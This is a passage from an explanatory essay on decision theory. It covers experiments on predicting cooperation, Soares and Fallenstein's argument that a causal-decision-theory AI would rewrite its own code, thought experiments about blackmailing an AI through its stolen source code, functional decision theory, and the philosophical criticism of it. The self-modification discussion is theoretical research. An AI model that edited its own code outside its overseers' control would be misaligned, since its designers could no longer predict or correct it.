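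In the first round, 74.5% of the students chose to split. The guessers correctly identified 59.8% of the students who split and 44.8% of those who didn't, which makes them right about 56% of the time overall. They would have scored 74.5% by guessing "split" every time. They guessed "split" for 59.8% of the cooperators and 55.2% of the defectors, a gap of 4.6 percentage points. (Newcomb's problem needs a gap of 0.1 points, and the token trade needs 50.)

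Even this small gap seems to come from the wrong kind of signal, a student's gender, which doesn't depend on whether the student decides to split the money or take it all. Seeing a student's face didn't make first-round guesses any more accurate than knowing the student's gender. In that round, 86.0% of the women and 61.4% of the men chose to split, and the guessers expected a difference in that direction. This is Mr. Psi's method with gender in place of religion. The guesses improved in the second round, when the guessers knew what each pair had done in the first. But CDT has no difficulty with a reputation based on past actions, because people controlled those actions when they took them.

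Other work on faces gives Soares little more support. Lohse, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2024) tested still photographs and concluded that facial cues play a limited and nuanced role in signalling cooperativeness. Slepian and Ames (2016) suggest that where faces do predict trustworthiness, it may be because people who have always been treated as trustworthy come to act that way. The face would then predict the behaviour without depending on any particular decision.

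These experiments give little support to the claim that people commonly leak the right kind of information to strangers, but they don't refute Soares. Friends and colleagues know far more about each other than these strangers did. The players also chose freely, so nobody can say how they would have come across if they had been about to make a different choice.

### How common are the cases that matter?

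David Lewis equated the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's problem in 1979, partly to answer people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to teach us anything about rationality. He replied that prisoner's dilemmas happen all the time, and that one is a Newcomb problem whenever each prisoner's choice is good enough evidence of what the other will do. Lewis also defended defecting, so someone can accept everything Soares says about how common Newcomb problems are and still keep CDT.

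Unlike Soares, the philosopher R. A. Briggs argues in *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* that cases where the rival decision rules disagree are rare. Briggs also argues that you can often deal with these cases by changing some other part of the problem's description, without settling which rule is right.

Soares and Briggs partly count different things. Soares counts every situation where people act on what they know about how you decide, including the many where he admits that CDT does fine. Briggs counts only those where the choice of decision rule changes what you should do. Newcomblike problems may well be the norm on Soares's count, but to show that CDT often fails, he needs cases of the kind Briggs counts, and he offers few.

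Long before Soares, the philosopher David Gauthier described people as "translucent" in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. He argued that among such people, a person can benefit from being a conditional cooperator, someone who cooperates with those who seem to be conditional cooperators too. Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier among those with similar ideas.

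Whether it does pay depends on how well people recognise each other and on how many cooperators there are. Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, p the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that one of them mistakes a cheat for a cooperator. With the token trade's payoffs, a conditional cooperator averages 100 + 100rp − 100(1 − r)q dollars per meeting, and a cheat averages 100 + 200rq. The cooperator does better if p/q is greater than 2 + (1 − r)/r. This threshold is 3 if half the population are conditional cooperators, and 11 if a tenth are.

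Robert Frank, the economist behind the 1993 experiment, also argues in *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005) that altruism could survive evolutionary competition if some observable feature signalled it reliably. Biologists call this the green beard hypothesis, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers both a green beard and a tendency to help others who have one.

Frank was replying to Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, who had tested the idea in the laboratory. In *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), they also found that people predicted choices in a prisoner's dilemma better than chance, but the selfish players earned more than the conditional cooperators.

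## From the posts to functional decision theory

Soares had promised a post on why a machine using CDT would rewrite itself, but it seems never to have appeared. Three months after the third post, he made the argument with Benja Fallenstein, a colleague at MIRI, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). They wanted a precise definition of the best decision, even one that no computer could run. They thought that people who couldn't say what a good decision is in theory were not ready to build machines that approximate one.

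### Why a CDT agent would rewrite itself

Whether a CDT agent will rewrite itself to take one box depends on whether Ω has already made its prediction. Suppose that Ω is right 99% of the time. Before Ω predicts, the rewrite will probably cause it to put the million in. One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the change. After Ω predicts, the same change can only lose the agent $1,000, so the agent refuses it even for free.

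This is precommitment, or binding yourself in advance to a later action. Soares had already mentioned in the third post that a CDT agent who saw his job interview coming would precommit to being bold.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which an agent can rewrite itself, someone then copies it, both copies can rewrite themselves again, and finally they play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. The payoffs are the same as in the token trade, in hundreds of dollars. At the first chance, a CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change and get 2 each instead of 1. If it somehow misses that chance, it turns down the second one, even though its goals haven't changed. The other copy is now causally separate, so the agent assumes that rewriting itself would only make it cooperate with an opponent it can't influence.

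The rewritten agent therefore still has some of CDT's problems. It does whatever would have been best according to a causal graph drawn when it was rewritten, so it does well in Newcomblike problems that begin later but badly in any that had already begun. Some LessWrong users call its new theory "Son-of-CDT".

Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT because they think the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. They report that two defenders of CDT, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the inconsistency over time and call it rational. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, rejects CDT but points out that wanting to rewrite yourself proves little. If Ω paid millions to people who believed that Paris is in Ohio, acquiring the belief might be worthwhile, but the belief would still be false. The argument from self-modification is stronger as a prediction about machines.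 Designers shouldn't expect a machine that follows CDT and can edit its own code to keep following CDT.

### Blackmail and the original source code

The unrepaired flaw matters most if someone can obtain a machine's old code. Soares and Fallenstein start with a simpler case called Counterfactual Blackmail. An AI system has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can perfectly predict any system from its source code obtains this system's code. She then writes a virus that would crash the market, costing her and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the system will stop it. The researcher will release the virus only if she is quite sure that the system will pay.

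Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so a CDT system pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A system that would refuse would never face the demand. A CDT system that saw the danger before the researcher got its code would precommit to refusing.

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the system's original code, and the system gets a chance to rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides. The researcher uses the original code to predict what the system will do with this chance. Now the CDT system leaves itself unpatched, because it assumes its choice can't affect the researcher's model of it. If the model predicts that the system will refuse to pay, the system doesn't need a patch. If the model predicts that it will pay, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and a patched system will lose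 $150 million instead of $100 million. On some ways of drawing the graph, the system would even pay $49 million to stop anyone from patching it.

Soares gave the same explanation on LessWrong to the commenter who had asked about this kind of blackmail in his Purdue talk and suspected the blackmailer of cheating by "going back in time". Soares replied that the blackmailer doesn't force the system to do anything and doesn't even need to run a simulation, since checking which decision theory the code uses is enough. The system could still protect itself, but it wrongly concludes that it is too late. A CDT agent repairs the flaws it recognises by its own standards, but it doesn't recognise this one.

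Source code also explains why a machine without a human face would encounter Newcomblike problems, which the third post left open. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who know their system well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them in a prisoner's dilemma. If the programmers do whatever they predict the system will do, a cooperating system averages 1.8 and a defecting one 1.2. The token trade needed a match of only 75%. But the 90% is an assumption rather than a measurement of how well programmers can predict a capable system.

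### Choosing policies and algorithms

Soares and Fallenstein discuss two repairs. The first is policy selection. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. The agent picks the policy that looks best before it observes anything and then sticks to it. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the best policy is to refuse if the virus appears, because the virus never appears if the agent has that policy. Decision theorists call theories that use policy selection "updateless", since the agent chooses its policy without updating on what it observes.

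Policy selection alone doesn't help in Retro Blackmail if the agent still uses a causal graph, because the researcher's model of the agent is still causally separate from it. The second repair has the agent ask what would happen if its decision algorithm had a different output, both in the agent and in any model of it. In an imagined world where the agent refuses, the researcher's model refuses too. Soares and Fallenstein call this imagined situation a logical counterfactual.

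It is hard to say what would be true in a logical counterfactual, because a deterministic algorithm has only one possible output for a given input. One proposal uses mathematical proofs. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it searches the policies for a proof that the outcome follows if its algorithm selects that policy. It chooses the first policy for which it finds a proof.

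This can go badly wrong. Take a program that always outputs "low", in a game where "high" pays 3, "medium" pays 2 and "low" pays 1. You can prove that the program doesn't output "medium". In ordinary logic anything follows from a false assumption, so you can also prove that if it outputs "medium", it gets 3. The search may then pick "medium" as the program's best choice. (Soares and Fallenstein note that the search avoids this particular error when the program is choosing for itself.)

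Soares and Fallenstein describe another odd result, from a game between a human and a machine that can predict her. Each writes down a number from 0 to 10 and receives that many dollars if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. The human knows that the machine can predict her, so she writes 9. The machine predicts this and writes 1, so it does worse because it is good at predicting. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals exists.

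### Functional decision theory

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT), which builds on the second repair. They explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both will show 7336, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the systems' behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. If both calculators are also pink, their colours are merely correlated, since buying a green one in Paris would not change the colour of one in Tokyo.

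In their view, a good predictor contains something like a second calculator, which works out what your decision procedure will output. The rules for CDT and FDT then look very similar:

- **CDT:** choose the a that maximizes E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]
- **FDT:** choose the a that maximizes E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here V is the payoff, x is what the agent has observed, P is its set of probabilities and G is its graph. A CDT agent intervenes on the node for its physical action, while an FDT agent intervenes on a node for the output of its decision procedure. The FDT agent's graph includes logical links as well as causal ones.

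In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this node to both the agent's action and Ω's prediction. Setting the node to "one box" gives a 99% chance that the red box is full, and setting it to "both" gives a 1% chance, so the agent takes one box.

In the smoking lesion problem, an arrow runs from the decision procedure's node to smoking, but none runs to cancer. The risk of cancer is the same whatever the procedure outputs, so the agent smokes. An agent following FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as under EDT, and smokes in the smoking lesion, as under CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares consider these the better choices.

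They support the distinction with an argument from Yudkowsky's earlier work. A CDT agent would accept a binding precommitment to take one box if it were offered before Ω's prediction, but would turn down a binding precommitment never to smoke, even if it were offered before any cancer developed. The predictor therefore differs from the lesion even by causal standards.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the smoking lesion is a poor test of EDT. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation with cancer would disappear. They prefer a case in which you may have termites that would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor writes to ask for $1,000, but only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that there are no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, since paying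 can't remove termites.

The formulas also treat observations differently. A CDT agent takes what it has seen as settled, while an FDT agent uses it only to select which node to set, and may imagine that it would have seen something else if its output had been different. An FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000 behind even if both of Ω's boxes are transparent and it can see the million. For the same reason, it pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching the city.

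An FDT agent also refuses most blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage, and makes the demand only if she predicts payment. If she wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses, even when it is holding the blackmail letter and knows that she has made a mistake. If her error rate is above 0.1%, it pays.

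### What was new in 2017

Much of this was already in the posts. Soares had located CDT's error in the intervention, described logical connections between copies, and argued that Ω doesn't treat anyone unfairly. The posts did not include the formula or the explanation of why a prediction depends on your choice but a lesion does not. They also did not discuss anything like leaving $1,000 behind when you can see that the other box is full.

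Yudkowsky had already published the central idea in 2010 as timeless decision theory, and Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with finding it independently. They trace the idea of combining it with policy selection to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which he posted on LessWrong in 2009. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this earlier work and claim a single simple rule as their own contribution.

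Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory are all logical decision theories. They differ mainly in what the agent chooses and how it uses its observations. The FDT formula selects one action at a time, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects policies, which would bring FDT close to Dai's updateless theory. Abram Demski, replying to a critic on LessWrong, described FDT as an umbrella term for MIRI-style theories and said its vagueness was partly deliberate.

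### Should you take the bomb?

Academic philosophers have mostly been unpersuaded. Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). (A related paper by Soares and Benjamin Levinstein did appear in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020.)

Schwarz thinks FDT gives "insane recommendations". Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Under FDT, you should not pay, because people who don't pay rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer one of your options.

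*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives a more violent example. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you, predicted that you would take Right, and so put the bomb in Left. She would have put no bomb there if she had predicted that you would take Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. According to MacAskill, FDT implies that you should take Left, even though you can see the bomb. He thinks any acceptable theory must imply that you should choose the better outcome when you are certain what each option will bring.

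Demski replied that you can't judge the choice apart from how people come to face it. Before the prediction, someone disposed to take Left can expect to save $100 and has almost no chance of burning. Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, you can infer from seeing a bomb that you are not the simulation, and even an updateless agent takes Right. This reply doesn't help if the simulation saw a bomb too. Carlsmith doesn't find MacAskill's objection decisive, but he finds it very unclear how much of your knowledge to set aside when choosing a policy.

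The two sides measure success differently. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which kind of agent ends up richer, counting the situations it never gets into. Schwarz asks who does better once they are in a given situation. Once blackmailed, a CDT agent who pays does better than an FDT agent who doesn't. In a later comment he agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but denied that this shows their choices are rational. For a world like ours, he would design a CDT agent that cares about others and has some pride, so that it would refuse blackmail because it hated giving in. MacAskill similarly separates the question of which act is right from the question of what sort of person to be, and thinks a causal theorist can answer both.

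### Who is running your algorithm?

A second group of objections concerns subjunctive dependence. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign means "positive" there, but different functions if it means "negative". MacAskill concludes that no physical fact settles whether a predictor is running your algorithm, or therefore what FDT tells you to do. Demski replied that other decision theories also have trouble with agents that are physical programs, and that FDT at least addresses the problem. That is fair, but it doesn't provide a criterion for when two physical systems are running the same algorithm.

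MacAskill also points out that most predictors wouldn't need to model your reasoning. If Scots tended to take one box and the English two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where you were from. An FDT agent would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. Demski had suggested that defenders of FDT could accept that outcome.

If they do, Soares's claim about everyday life is weaker. The experiments on strangers found modest accuracy at best, and some of it came from cues such as gender. When people judge each other that way, an FDT agent should act as a CDT agent would. The two would act differently only when people work through how someone else thinks, which is more plausible between old friends, or between programmers and their program.

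Yudkowsky and Soares call the third difficulty FDT's main drawback. An FDT agent has to ask what would be true if a mathematical function gave an output that it doesn't give. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible. Schwarz worries that anything would follow from such a premise, as in the example of the program that always outputs "low". He also doubts that an agent's probabilities could remain coherent while it supposed something that contradicts arithmetic.

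Kocurek follows CDT himself, but in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* he thinks the problem is narrower than this and can be solved. "The number on the winning ticket might have been 12" makes sense even if the number was 7, whereas "7 might have been 12" doesn't. Likewise, you can suppose that *whatever algorithm you use* had given a different output, because you might have used a different algorithm. You run into a counterpossible only if you are certain which function you are running and hold that fixed. People are hardly ever certain of this, but a machine that can read its own source code might be, and MIRI developed functional decision theory with such machines in mind.

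For those cases, Kocurek suggests treating the impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's symbols mean, while the theorist describing the agent keeps using ordinary logic. The agent's probabilities can then stay coherent. He admits he has no general rule for which changes of meaning are reasonable, so an engineer still couldn't use his proposal to draw an FDT agent's graph.

### The dispute in 2026

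The argument over how to measure success continues in Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), which objects that writers on both sides, including Joyce and Soares, say a theory gets a case right without defining good performance. Sjölander proposes comparing the results each theory would produce if it were imposed on a whole population. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is one of his own, "personal decision theory", in which agents maximize their estimate of what they *personally* would get from each action. His measure makes the comparison precise, but a critic like Schwarz could still deny that a population's average winnings show which choice is rational.

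The statistician Radford Neal (2026) offers a new defense of CDT in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. He argues that a realistic predictor would rely on statistical patterns, and that you should then take both boxes. But he thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you are, taking one box causes the predictor to fill it. A CDT agent can therefore choose to take just one box.

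If MacAskill is right about how FDT treats statistical predictors, FDT and Neal's version of CDT lead to the same choices in both of these situations. They still differ on the prisoner's dilemma, where Neal recommends defecting. Carlsmith doesn't think uncertainty about which copy you are can rescue CDT in a game like the mirror token trade, since a CDT agent defects there whichever copy it is.
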